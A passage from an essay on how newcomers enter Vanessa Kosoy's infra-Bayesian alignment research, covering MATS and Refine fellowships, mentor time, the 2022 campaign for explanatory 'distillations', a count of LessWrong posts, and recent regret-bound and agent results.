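All three went beyond reading, and at least two of them produced new mathematics. But they are only the scholars who left a public record, so their success rate may not be typical of the whole group. Kosoy took on scholars in at least two MATS winter programs, and neither she nor MATS appears to have published how many there were. In 2023 she linked to three pieces of work by her first cohort and said that the most impressive was still unpublished. She added that one member, whom she did not name but who may have been Szucs, now had a long-term position working on the agenda.

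Fewer people stay for two years than prove one theorem, and staying is probably more valuable to the agenda. Someone who leaves after a first result takes months of learning with them. The course would hardly have been possible if Szucs hadn't stayed long enough to pass on what he knew.

The number of jobs limits how many others can follow him. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding bid by Kosoy, listed the members of her research group as herself and Appel. The group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. She wanted to hire and train a third researcher, but the bid raised nothing. The risks she listed were failing to find a suitable person, hiring someone who wasn't skilled enough, and choosing the wrong research direction. A fellowship is a cheap way to reduce the first two risks, because both sides can find out in a few months whether the person can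 do the work. But a fellow who can do it still needs a salary afterwards.

Counting fellows may also miss people like Vinayak Pathak, Kosoy's co-author on the bandits paper. It is unclear whether he was ever a fellow, and a strong researcher may need only a problem and a collaborator.

### Refine and the attempt to skip the learning

One programme was meant to let newcomers skip the work of learning an existing agenda. Adam Shimi, who had written the 2021 guide to infra-Bayesianism, ran a research incubator called Refine at the AI company Conjecture from August to October 2022. He thought the field needed many more approaches to alignment, and that the available mentoring steered newcomers towards the few it already had. He wanted to produce more people like Kosoy, each with a radically different agenda of their own.

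Conjecture therefore planned for the five participants to spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how one can come to know anything about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing. Shimi gave the feedback himself, as a generalist, to avoid tying anyone to one agenda or taking up the time of the few established researchers. Two participants already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

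In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scores the programme zero out of five on its stated target. Two participants were pursuing research ideas of their own, but not radically different ones, and a third was still developing theirs. Another had moved towards a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the last felt they had to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi was pleased with much else. The participants had written about 25 posts, all of them said they would highly recommend the programme, and several researchers told him that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply.

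He blamed the failure partly on advertising in places that reached only one kind of person, which left no chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants did well on the traits he thought independent research requires, such as generating ideas or tolerating insecurity, but each needed to improve on at least one. His third explanation bears most directly on how much newcomers need to learn. He now thought that participants should have started with explicit exercises, practice at finding flaws in models of alignment, and an overview of current research. Much of his feedback had gone into making their ideas relevant to the problem, which they could have done themselves if they had learned more first.

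Even people who don't intend to work on an existing agenda seem to need much of what its members know. They may need less of the notation and more understanding of why earlier attempts fell short.

Zero out of five is weak evidence that such a programme can't work. Even if each participant had a one-in-five chance of founding a new agenda, which would be very high, all five would fail about a third of the time. Three months is also very short. Kosoy's agenda took years, and nobody would have recognised it as a success after its first twelve weeks. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the five, has since co-written the Iliad course materials, which make formal research easier for others to enter.

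Shimi didn't run a second cohort. He had come to doubt that creating new researchers was the right goal, because it left the hard question of how to solve alignment to whoever came next. He also thought he was worse at this kind of work than almost everyone else doing it, and that his own research was more neglected.

### Mentor time

Shimi's decision illustrates a general difficulty. The people best able to bring newcomers into a formal agenda are those who would otherwise be doing its research, and demand from applicants does not increase their number.

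The summer 2026 figures from MATS suggest that it had more suitable theory applicants than places for them. Of the applicants who ticked Theory and reached the final stage, 33% were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 23% for Empirical. But only 48% of the ranked theory applicants received an offer, compared with 73% of the ranked empirical applicants. As a result, 39 of the 63 people on the waiting list had ticked Theory. The gap in offer rates is consistent with a shortage of mentors but doesn't prove one, because some streams may rank more people than they expect to take.

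Adding fellows can also make it harder for a mentor to help each one. Dovetail's organiser let his four fellows choose whatever interested them most, and they chose four different projects. He found he couldn't keep up with all of them technically and was less useful to each fellow as a result. He thought some would have been equally happy on a shared project, where an hour of his time could have helped several people. Kosoy helps several people at once through a group call, in a stream where everyone is learning the same theory.

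In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. MATS found that mentors who provided less value tended to have very little time or little experience. The value of peers is encouraging for an agenda with few experts, because fellows can read papers together and catch each other's mistakes without using a mentor's time. This works less well when only one fellow in the cohort is studying infra-Bayesianism.

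Staff can take over some of the mentors' work. In the winter of 2023–24, the median MATS mentor reported accomplishing 10% more because of the program's research managers, who help fellows plan and stay on track. Published exposition can also save mentors time. Kosoy's lectures for her MATS scholars are now online, so she doesn't have to give them again. She has only an hour a week for the whole group, and can spend it looking at somebody's failed proof instead of defining an infradistribution.

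Introductions can also save mentors' time, a benefit that the break-even calculation for readers left out. Suppose a mentor can spare 40 hours for each cohort, and each fellow needs 10 hours of basic explanation and 10 hours of help with research. The mentor can take two fellows, or four if a textbook replaces the basic explanation. The textbook doesn't increase the number of fellows, however, if the programme has money for only two.

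### From cohort to cause

Fellows' later publications are subject to the same selection effect as the 2025 course, because MATS made offers to fewer than 6% of its applicants in summer 2026. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and people can't easily know what they would have done otherwise. Only 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months.

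MATS (2026) studied its own selection process and found that what applicants submitted explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a programming test predicted who was admitted but not how mentors rated them. The ratings cover only admitted applicants, so the same information would probably predict more across the whole pool. Still, admission must be largely luck for applicants near the borderline.

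That luck makes a comparison possible, because the people just below the line are about as able as those just above it, and MATS has the names of both. In summer 2026, 36 people who had ticked Theory received offers and 39 were on the waiting list. In three years, someone could look up all 75 and count how many in each group had published new results in a formal agenda. The groups would not be quite equal, since mentors ranked those on the waiting list lower, and some of them may have found places elsewhere. Drawing lots among applicants whom a mentor considers equally good would give a fairer comparison.

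One cohort would be too small to show whether a fellowship helps people publish formal work. Suppose 10% of borderline applicants would publish such work without a fellowship and 30% would with one. A study would need about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, so it might find enough theorists within a year, but their results would take much longer to appear. Dovetail could never run such a study alone. Even if half of all fellows in a programme like it eventually published a paper, a cohort of four would produce none about one time in sixteen.

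Someone other than the organisers should judge the results. At PIBBSS, six of the eight mentors who gave a rating scored their fellow's project outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, but they had helped to shape those projects. MATS found that the separate marks its mentors give a fellow mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that the marks reflect a general impression. Refine had a better plan, in which Kosoy, Wentworth and three other researchers agreed in advance to look at some of the participants' work and say whether it excited them. Shimi's retrospective mentions positive and negative feedback from researchers but doesn't give their individual verdicts. He and Dovetail's organiser were frank about failure, which makes their reports more believable than most, but they also decided what counted as failure.

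Even if a programme passed this test, the result would not show which part of it had worked, because fellows get money, a mentor, colleagues, a deadline and explanations all at once. Measuring the effect of the explanations would require varying them while keeping the rest the same. Iliad is well placed to try this, because it runs both a month of teaching, the Intensive, and a research fellowship. It could admit fellows first and then choose at random which of them begin with the Intensive, so that any later difference in their research could be attributed to the teaching. Without random assignment, comparing fellows who took the Intensive with those who did not would be misleading, because strong performance in the Intensive is one way to get into the fellowship.

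## The campaign for more explainers

In the spring of 2022 some alignment researchers acted on Olah and Carter's argument and tried to get more explanations written. John Wentworth started the campaign that April with a LessWrong post, *Call For Distillers* (2022). Alignment researchers call exposition "distillation". One reader of the post objected to the word because distilling in chemistry concentrates something, while a dense proof usually needs diluting with examples and pictures.

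### Wentworth's proposal

Wentworth thought that many technical alignment researchers were mediocre or worse at writing up their work for others, and that those who could do it well spent a lot of time on it. He gave the example of his own finding that two definitions of an abstraction are equivalent. One defines it as information that many parts of a system carry redundantly, and the other as information that still matters far away. The speed of a turning gear fits both definitions, since any patch of the gear reveals it and little else about the gear affects distant parts of the machine. Explaining the finding took so much work that his post came out about two months after he had the rough mathematics. Even then, he didn't think the explanation was especially good, and he still hadn't written about why the result was interesting.

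Wentworth proposed two kinds of job. An independent distiller would choose published research, explain its purpose and the intuition behind its argument, and find new examples. An adjunct distiller would work with one researcher or team and regularly write up their thinking. A month earlier, Demski had advertised a job much like the second, for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism. Wentworth's own example was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, apparently as preparation for doing research himself. Wentworth expected many people to use explaining as preparation for research, though he thought those who kept explaining would become better at it.

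He thought few people could come up with intuitive examples while reading mathematics or find the central idea of an argument. A distiller would also have to do most of the work of communicating with both the researcher and the reader. Adjuncts would first have to find a researcher willing to work with them, and then write decent pieces quickly.

Some readers saw problems with leaving explanation to specialists. A mathematician who works in two areas of geometry was sceptical about expecting less explanation from researchers. In one area authors have to explain their work thoroughly, while in the other incomplete explanations are standard, which the mathematician admitted sometimes lets people move faster. Another reader warned that academics might treat a clearer rewrite of somebody else's paper as plagiarism. This reader had described such a project on a forum for academics and drawn many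 accusations, although some accusers seem to have thought the rewrite was meant for a journal. If this reaction is common, people who explain others' work risk their reputations as well as going without credit.

### Three days for one short argument

Later that month Wentworth tried out the idea by posting *[Request for Distillation] Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning* (2022), a short piece of mathematics without examples or motivation that he hoped someone else would make readable.

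The argument concerns an agent whose choices are efficient, meaning that no other choices would do better in one possible world without doing worse in another. Under standard conditions one can then give each world a weight, which acts like a probability, so that the agent's choices maximise the weighted total of its payoffs. Suppose the agent sees the sky before deciding whether to take an umbrella:

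| World | Weight | Payoff with umbrella | Payoff without |
|---|---|---|---|
| cloudy, then rain | 0.3 | 5 | 0 |
| cloudy, then dry | 0.2 | 5 | 8 |
| clear, then rain | 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| clear, then dry | 0.4 | 5 | 8 |

The total is a sum over worlds, and the agent's choice under a cloudy sky doesn't affect the payoffs in clear worlds, so it can ignore those worlds when comparing its options. In the cloudy worlds, taking the umbrella contributes 2.5 to the total and leaving it contributes 1.6. Dividing both by 0.5, the combined weight of the cloudy worlds, gives 5 and 3.2, the ordinary expected payoffs given clouds. The agent therefore acts as if it had updated its beliefs on seeing the clouds, although no one gave it a rule for updating. An agent that plans for the worst case can't ignore the clear worlds, which is why infra-Bayesianism needs its extra constant.

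Wentworth estimated that writing a readable version would take him a full day, or three to four hours if he already had the idea in mind. A reader named Jacob offered $500 for one, and Thomas Kwa took up the offer with *Deriving Conditional Expected Utility from Pareto-Efficient Decisions* (2022). Kwa needed two or three hours to understand the mathematics, but the whole piece took him about three days, plus about two hours of Wentworth's time. He still wasn't satisfied. The point now seemed fairly obvious to him, and he thought he had used far too many words on it.

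If Kwa worked eight-hour days, he spent 24 hours to save Wentworth about six. That was barely worthwhile if an hour of a founder's time is worth five of a newcomer's. If Wentworth could have done the job himself in four hours, Kwa saved him only two, and the exchange wasn't worthwhile. These figures leave out any benefit to readers, and a practised explainer would presumably be faster. Kwa concluded that others should explain the work of researchers who write less well than Wentworth, or talk to researchers who are too busy to write down their ideas.

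The exchange also improved the research a little. Kwa had asked why the argument needed several decisions when it seemed to work for one. Wentworth admitted that his first answer wasn't very good and tried again. With a single decision, one can just as well describe the agent as caring only about what it observes, without referring to the world behind the observations. With enough decisions based on different observations, the possible combinations of observations can outnumber the possible worlds, which makes a description in terms of worlds more compact. Kwa worked out a counting argument for this and included it as a further, more speculative step.

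### A contest and a practicum

The largest response to the Call, among those with published figures, was a student contest that an effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley ran in spring 2022. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Entrants had to choose a piece of alignment research, explain the confusing part more clearly and add a new example or application.

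The organiser's first stated aim for the contest was to recruit computer science students who had never heard of effective altruism or alignment. Another was to engage students who were already interested, and the last was to "potentially" produce useful explanations. When someone asked whether independent researchers could enter, the organiser said no, because the contest was meant to help build up university groups. This excluded many of the people best placed to explain difficult research.

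The contest drew 165 responses to its interest form and 48 entries from 26 universities. The organiser awarded 17 prizes worth about $9,000 in total. Adam Khoja of Berkeley won first prize for explaining Wentworth's programme of "selection theorems", which are results about the kinds of agent that tend to emerge from processes such as evolution or training. Gabriel Wu of Harvard won second prize for explaining a paper on small changes to images that fool a classifier.

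The organiser and helpers spent 130 to 150 hours, or about three hours per entry. The prize money came to about $190 per entry. If entrants worked as long on average as Kwa did, they earned about $8 an hour, so most of them probably entered for the experience or the recognition.

Five entries came from Berkeley, mostly from students who had never had contact with the group. The organiser counted this as a success and hoped the contest would lead a few more people into AI safety careers. The organiser also asked Wentworth for feedback and reported that the winner was at about the right level for MATS. A contest can therefore help find able people, though the winner, chosen from 48 entries, was probably able before the contest.

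In August 2022, Julian Hazell extended Wentworth's idea to effective altruism as a whole, where he thought people had too much to read, in *Another call for EA distillers*. The same month, *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* invited people who had taken an introductory alignment course to spend six weeks learning to write explanations. Its organisers planned for 9 to 20 participants, in groups of three or four. One of the two leaders was Callum McDougall, apparently the Cambridge student who had just won $500 in the contest.

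The organisers said they weren't sure what makes an explanation great, so they asked participants to form their own hypotheses in the first two weeks by discussing what explanations are for and studying how successful authors write. The third week was for understanding the chosen research, and the next two were for writing about it. In the sixth, participants would review how well their hypotheses had held up. One applicant found the start too theoretical and wanted to write something short in the first week and get feedback on it, which would have given participants two attempts instead of one. The organisers don't seem to have published any results, so it is unclear whether participants became better explainers or how many finished.

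### Does anyone know how to explain well?

In May 2022, one critic argued that both the Call and the contest relied on false assumptions. Encouraging people to write explanations works if many can already do it well and just need prompting, and offering money works if they can do it but have better-paid things to do. The critic thought that hardly anyone knows how to explain well, that even those who sometimes succeed can't do so reliably, and that the skill is hard to learn alone. If so, more encouragement and money would mostly produce mediocre explanations.

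The critic compared explaining to writing proofs. Bright high-school students write terrible proofs, but a university course reliably teaches them to write better ones. No such course exists for explaining. Mentors could help, but each can teach only a few people, and they tend to keep what they know within a small circle. The critic therefore wanted people to study explanation as a science.

Wentworth broadly agreed. He said the Call had been worth writing because it took him little time, but that it hadn't addressed the main obstacle to getting more good explanations. He still defended the use of money, arguing that even if few people explain well, funders can pay those few if they can find them. He thought finding them should be unusually easy because anyone can read an explanation, even people who know little about the subject. He recognised that readers may think they have understood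 something when they haven't, and his remedy was for them to use what they had supposedly learned.

The contest gives his claim some support. Each entry had two judges, drawn from five people working on alignment, and 19 of the 48 entries scored above average with both. If each judge had placed half the entries above average, about 12 would have scored above average with both judges had they scored independently, and 24 had they always agreed. The judges therefore seem to have agreed fairly well. But they already knew the field, so their agreement doesn't show that a newcomer would have learned anything from the entries.

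Jacob's experience with the bounty suggests the opposite. Wentworth had advised him to read the explanation and see whether he understood the idea, but Jacob felt he first had to interpret the original himself and then check whether Kwa had captured it. He gave up after two hours, saying he had underestimated how busy he would be, but was still happy to pay if someone he trusted thought the explanation was good enough. Wentworth's test is quicker, but it relies on readers judging whether they have understood, and he had warned that they can be wrong about this. Another reader of the Call suggested sitting next to someone from the intended audience and listening to them think aloud as they read, which would reveal some of these misunderstandings.

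The critic's follow-up, *Exposition as science* (2022), suggests ways people might get better at explaining, such as taking an overlooked kind of writing and making the best possible version of it. The critic had tried this with a blog of solutions to Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. Each exercise had a section on how to think about the problem, space for readers' questions, and several proofs where they existed. The critic covered about a third of the exercises before moving on.

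Another suggestion is that mathematical writers should consider four kinds of example. Most textbooks, the critic thinks, give obvious examples and sometimes surprising non-examples, and neglect the other two. The credal sets of infra-Bayesianism, which must be closed and convex, show the difference:

| Kind | Set of possible chances of heads |
|---|---|
| obvious example | everything from 0.4 to 0.6, including both ends |
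| surprising example | 0.5 alone, so ordinary probability is a special case |
| surprising non-example | everything strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, which lacks its ends |
| obvious non-example | 0.1 and 0.9 with nothing in between |

A reader who has seen only the first row could easily think that a credal set must express uncertainty about the coin's bias, or that the ends don't matter. A writer could follow this advice in an afternoon, but *Exposition as science* offers no measurements, so the advice rests on the critic's experience as a reader and writer.

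### Who benefited from the explanations

Someone later reviewed the campaign in a comment on *Call For Distillers*. Some of the explanations that followed had been great, but many seemed "kinda meh", and the reviewer had begun to flinch at posts with "distillation" in the title. The reviewer thought this was because beginners were writing explanations to teach themselves, which was reasonable for each of them, but their posts together made the good explanations harder to find. Olah and Carter count such noise as research debt, so the campaign may have added to the debt it was meant to reduce. The reviewer didn't blame the Call, which had asked for distillers and listed the skills they would need. Contests and fellowship exercises produce distillations, but they don't necessarily produce people who specialise in writing them. The reviewer was unsure how many of the explanations the Call had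 prompted.

An explanation can teach its author something, make readers aware of the research or enable them to do research of their own. The campaign provides the best evidence for the first of these effects. A commenter on the May 2022 criticism said that most explanations on LessWrong, including many of the commenter's own, had been useful exercises for the writer and useless to most other people. An alignment researcher who had spent months on explanatory writing suspected that it had taught him more than it would teach any reader. Writers have little reason to understate how much their work helps readers. Dovetail's organiser had his fellows write explainers so that they would learn from the writing.

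Most of the evidence about awareness concerns people who entered the contest. The contest attracted students who were new to the Berkeley group, and a couple of them later came to its reading groups or social events. The organiser, who hadn't studied computer science, found the entries helpful and knew a couple of other people who also did. *The benefits of distillation in research* argues that people who share terms and know what others are working on are less likely to talk past each other, so awareness has some value for research. But a student can know that a research programme exists without being able to follow any of its proofs.

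Nobody seems to have measured whether the explanations enabled readers to do research. The contest's judges scored depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility, all of which they could assess without asking a newcomer to read the entry. They could have asked a few students to read the entry and then solve an exercise, which is close to the check Wentworth recommended.

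The campaign may instead have led to new research through its writers. In December 2022 Magdalena Wache published *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, an illustrated account of Garrabrant's mathematical theory of cause and effect. The post links to Wentworth's Call and received 174 points, far more than most posts that cite the Call. Wache later wrote a paper with Garrabrant and four others on factored space models, which extends the theory. She worked on the paper during her 2024 fellowship at PIBBSS. Explaining the theory probably helped her learn it, though someone able to explain it that well might have contributed to it anyway.

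## What was published after the explanations appeared

Magdalena Wache explained a theory and then helped to extend it, but one case can't show how often this happens. Something closer to a count is possible for infra-Bayesianism, because LessWrong keeps a dated index of posts on the subject, from the first introduction in August 2020 to the end of 2025. With a few papers added, the index gives a fair picture of who published new results, when, and which explanations existed by then.

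### Counting the posts

The index contains 69 posts. In the table below, a post counts as a new result if its main contribution is a previously unpublished theorem, construction, example or experiment. It counts as an explanation if it mainly presents existing work, as interviews, exercises and overviews do. A post that announces a paper counts as that paper. The new results also include three papers missing from the index, one from 2025 and two from 2026.

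| Year | New results | Explanations | Proof appendices | Criticism and comment | Announcements | Other | First-time authors of new results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2021 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2026 | 2 | – | – | – | – | – | 16 |

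The two first-time authors in 2020 are Kosoy and Appel.

Some of these posts could have been classified differently. Matolcsi's technical companion post counts as a new result because he devised some of its examples. "Other" includes posts that are mostly about something else, such as an essay on the history of rationalism, and a few that are hard to place. Two of those are by Cole Wyeth, who works on the related theory of AIXI, and one is a prize entry. Counting them as new results would add one first-time author in 2023 and another in 2025.

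The index also shows no names on jointly written posts, so *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, from July 2023, may have another new author. It leaves out the short comments where Kosoy publishes some of her ideas, and some of her fellows' work never appeared. A count of posts also ignores their length, so the 83-page conference paper on decision-making from 2025 counts the same as a seven-minute post from a research sprint.

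Explanations came in two waves, and new authors followed each. Eight explanations appeared in 2022, followed by three new authors in 2023. Five explanations appeared in 2025, followed by sixteen new authors in 2026. Olah and Carter's argument predicts this order, but nearly all of these authors were in mentored programmes or working with Kosoy, so the timing alone can't show what the explanations contributed.

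Kosoy and Appel published only one post of new results in 2022. Explaining their work probably reduced their output only slightly, because outsiders wrote most of that year's explanations.

### From videos to a course in five parts

The most popular explanation of 2022 was *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a September video series for beginners. It received 140 points, more than the 111 for the original introduction. LessWrong users generally give explanations of infra-Bayesianism somewhat more points than new results, with a median of 41 against about 30.

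In March 2023 John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. The theory translates quite naturally, with the agent's worst case becoming the move of an opponent who picks a distribution from the permitted set. Kosoy later gave the journal version of her bandits paper the subtitle "Representing irreducible uncertainty as a zero-sum game". The translation leaves out the difficulty that an infra-Bayesian agent, unlike a player in a textbook game, doesn't start out knowing the rules and has to discover during the game which distributions its opponent may choose from.

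The contest result appeared on 9 May, about six weeks after the offer. In between, Matolcsi published a non-technical explanation, which may have been an entry. The offer and the result each received over 80 points, so many people were interested in such an explanation. Still, the index lists no introduction from those weeks with game theory in its title, and the bounty does not seem to have produced a text that later newcomers rely on.

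Kosoy wrote a long overview of her whole programme that April, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). It sets out the main problems, what she and others had learned about them, and the approaches she knew of for solving them. An overview like this makes the field easier to enter by showing newcomers where they could contribute, which textbooks rarely do. Her video lectures followed in October 2024.

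Kosoy and Appel now recommend Brittany Gelb's explanation, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, over their own. It appeared in five parts between May and December 2025. Gelb begins with the motivation, then spends a part on ordinary reinforcement learning, including policies, regret and traps. In the third part she repeats this material with credal sets in place of single distributions, so a reader who has followed the ordinary version only has to learn what changes.

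The fourth part covers decision processes in which the probability of an action's outcome can be a range. Such ranges can simplify a model of a complicated world. Suppose a robot's map treats two spots in a corridor as one place. Moving forward reaches the door 90% of the time from one spot and 60% from the other. No single probability is right for both, so the map uses the range from 60% to 90%. A robot that plans for 60% will do at least as well as it expects from either spot.

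Gelb doesn't go beyond credal sets until the fifth part, where she uses the more general objects to treat Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles about predictors. This delay saves the reader a lot of work. By LessWrong's estimates, the five main posts take 79 minutes to read, about as long as the first three posts of the 2020 sequence (82 minutes), but Gelb's proofs take 24 minutes, compared with 153 for the 2020 sequence's proofs.

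Votes for Gelb's parts fell from 57 for the first to 16 for the last, a decline much like that of the original sequence. Some readers studied the material closely. One noticed that the third part described the space of policies incorrectly. Another asked why an agent should assign ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses when it treats each one as a worst case. The answer was that the true environment is too complicated to be one of the agent's hypotheses, but a simplified description of it probably is one, and the agent can sensibly assign probabilities to such descriptions. One would expect comments like these if a good introduction brought in serious readers.

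### Results on learning against an opponent

While others were explaining the 2020 theory, Kosoy and Appel moved towards problems that learning theorists already study. The simplest is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees what each choice pays. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set, and an opponent may pick a different distribution from that set in every round. If V* is the best guaranteed payoff per round under the true hypothesis, the regret over T rounds is

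$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where r_t is the reward in round t. Suppose the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The second arm guarantees 0.4 per round, so the standard for 1,000 rounds is 400. A learner that earns 380 has a regret of 20, and one that earns 500 because the opponent was lenient has a negative regret.

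Kosoy proved that, in a broad class of such problems, a learner can keep its regret growing roughly no faster than the square root of T. She acknowledged that in one case her bound grew with the square of the number of dimensions, while others had proved a bound that grew only with the number itself. She also didn't know under what conditions a computer could run such a learner quickly, and she suggested extending the work from bandits to reinforcement learning, where actions also change what happens later.

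The next papers filled most of these gaps. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) reduced the dependence on dimension from quadratic to linear, so in ten dimensions the factor is 10 instead of 100. It also covered episodic reinforcement learning with a limited number of states. The best earlier bound there grew like T^⅔, where T is the number of episodes, and the new one grows like √T. Over a million episodes, that reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, before multiplying by factors that depend on the size of the problem.

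Their method adapts the decision-estimation coefficient, which learning theorists use to measure how hard a decision problem is. Roughly, it asks how much reward an agent must risk losing under the models that it can't yet distinguish from its current beliefs. Appel and Kosoy had to change what counts as hard to distinguish. Let one model say that a coin lands heads exactly half the time, and another that the chance lies anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Data from the first model never rule out the second, because a fair coin is one of the things the second allows. Data from the second can rule out the first, since the coin might have a chance of 0.4. They therefore use a distance that is zero in one direction and positive in the other:

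$$D(\Psi \to \Phi) = \max_{\mu \in \Psi}\, \min_{\nu \in \Phi} D(\mu, \nu).$$

The distance from Ψ to Φ is the largest gap between any distribution in Ψ and the closest distribution to it in Φ. It is small when Ψ lies almost inside Φ. With the theory, one can determine which classes of models an agent can learn with regret that grows like T raised to a power less than 1. The theory doesn't cover whether an agent could do the necessary calculations in a reasonable time.

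Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, applied a related idea to prediction. A learner may name several possible answers. It is right if one of them is correct and the true hypothesis permits all of them, so it can't succeed just by naming every answer. Kosoy proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes over N predictions either stays bounded, grows like √N or grows like N, depending on the problem. For 10,000 predictions, √N growth means at most hundreds of mistakes if the hidden factors are small.

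Kosoy and Pathak returned to the question of speed in October 2026, with some help from AI models. Their learner tracks the set of average outcomes each arm could plausibly produce and chooses the arm with the best worst case. When the observed outcomes don't fit, it enlarges the set. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the set's size, so there can be only about log T enlargements.

A simple version plays every chosen arm for a fixed block of n rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it loses about n in blocks with surprising results and about T/√n from noise in the other blocks, where T is the total number of rounds. With a million rounds and blocks of 10,000, each loss is about 10,000. The better version ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which reduces each loss to about 1,000.

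This solves the speed problem for a narrow case, where the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball and the constraints are linear. If the outcomes fill a simplex instead, the problem becomes NP-hard, so a polynomial-time learner for it would give polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP.

Academic reviewers have accepted much of this work. The 2024 bandits paper began as Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University and appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The paper with Appel appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2025, and the one on ambiguous predictions appeared there in 2026. These results weaken Matolcsi's 2023 complaint that hardly anyone had proved good properties of infra-Bayesian agents. But nearly all of the theorems were written by two people who had been involved from the start.

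### The first agents that run

The May 2026 paper by Aryal and fourteen colleagues tests a working infra-Bayesian agent on small problems and proves no major theorem. The team first gave the agent a single ordinary prior and confirmed that it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

They then tried the two arms from the example above, with ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm and secured 0.4 per round. The Bayesian agents did worse in their worst cases, but the team had made each of them certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. The team notes that a Bayesian agent with its belief spread evenly over the permitted range would also have chosen the second arm. The test is therefore better evidence that the infra-Bayesian agent works as intended than that it has an advantage over sensible Bayesian methods.

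Their test with traps is more informative. One arm pays more often than the other, but in a risky world it sometimes costs the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gives no probability to the world being risky:

| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
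| 1% risky | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Planning for the worst protects the agent against a badly wrong prior, but the agent performs considerably worse when the world is mostly safe. The theory predicts this, and readers can now see figures for how much worse it performs.

The agent also handled Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. The closed box held 10 or nothing, and the second box always held 1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α. Taking only the closed box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and the agent switched at that point.

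The agent can't yet handle problems whose state changes, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. The learners in the theoretical papers have much better guarantees, but nobody has yet combined the two approaches.

### How the new authors got in

The table lists everyone in the count who joined Kosoy and Appel in publishing new results, and what the public record shows about how they came to the subject.

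| Author | First new result | Known route |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely Szucs (apparently posting as Yegreg) | February 2023 | MATS research sprint |
| David Matolcsi | February 2023 | Kosoy's stream at MATS |
| Viktoria Malyasova | March 2023 | tested the problem sheet, then joined Kosoy's stream |
| hannagabor | May 2024 | unclear |
| Marcus Ogren | April 2025 | married to Kosoy and commented on her drafts |
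| fourteen newcomers and Paul Rapoport | May 2026 | a team that Rapoport mentored in the SPAR programme |
| Vinayak Pathak | October 2026 | asked Kosoy about her mentorship projects in 2025 |

In the more than five years before 2026, five newcomers published new results, and at least four of them could ask Kosoy questions directly. Pathak now lists Kosoy's research group, CORAL, as his affiliation. CORAL had only Kosoy and Appel when she tried to raise money for a third researcher, so it seems to have found one. The public record contains no clear case of someone publishing a theorem after reading an explanation alone.

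Explanations could still have mattered, because a fellow who arrives prepared can do more in three months. Malyasova is the best example. Besides testing the problem sheet, she published an explanation of a theorem about when Bayesian agents come to agree, eleven months before her own result on mortal players. Eleven people other than the founders wrote or co-wrote explanations in the index, and she is the only one with a new result listed afterwards. Matolcsi published his result first and his explanation two months later. One in eleven is close to the one in ten assumed earlier for people who finish an introduction, but people who write explanations are much more committed than people who read them.

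A prize for outsiders made little difference. ALTER, which supports researchers working on learning-theoretic alignment, announced one in September 2022 together with a fast track into research. LessWrong lists one entry, which a user called Lorxus posted at the end of September 2023, though others may have entered privately. Lorxus had spent part of that summer on *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a re-explanation of about 12,000 words, and so had also gone from explaining the theory to trying to add to it. The index does not seem to list a winner. A prize is also an uncertain reward for someone who would need months of unpaid study before starting.

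The SPAR team's paper is the strongest evidence so far that explanations can lead to new work. Neither founder is an author, and a third person supervised the project. The paper cites two parts of Gelb's sequence, on why Bayesian methods fail and on what infra-Bayesian agents can learn, and the team must have needed an accessible account to bring fourteen people from many universities up to speed. But for the technical core it cites Appel's 2020 post on inframeasures, including for the fact that lets the agent store only the corners of an infinite set. Gelb had explained credal sets thoroughly but covered the more general objects only in her last part, published five months before the paper. The newcomers, or at least their mentor, still had to use the posts that the founders no longer recommend.

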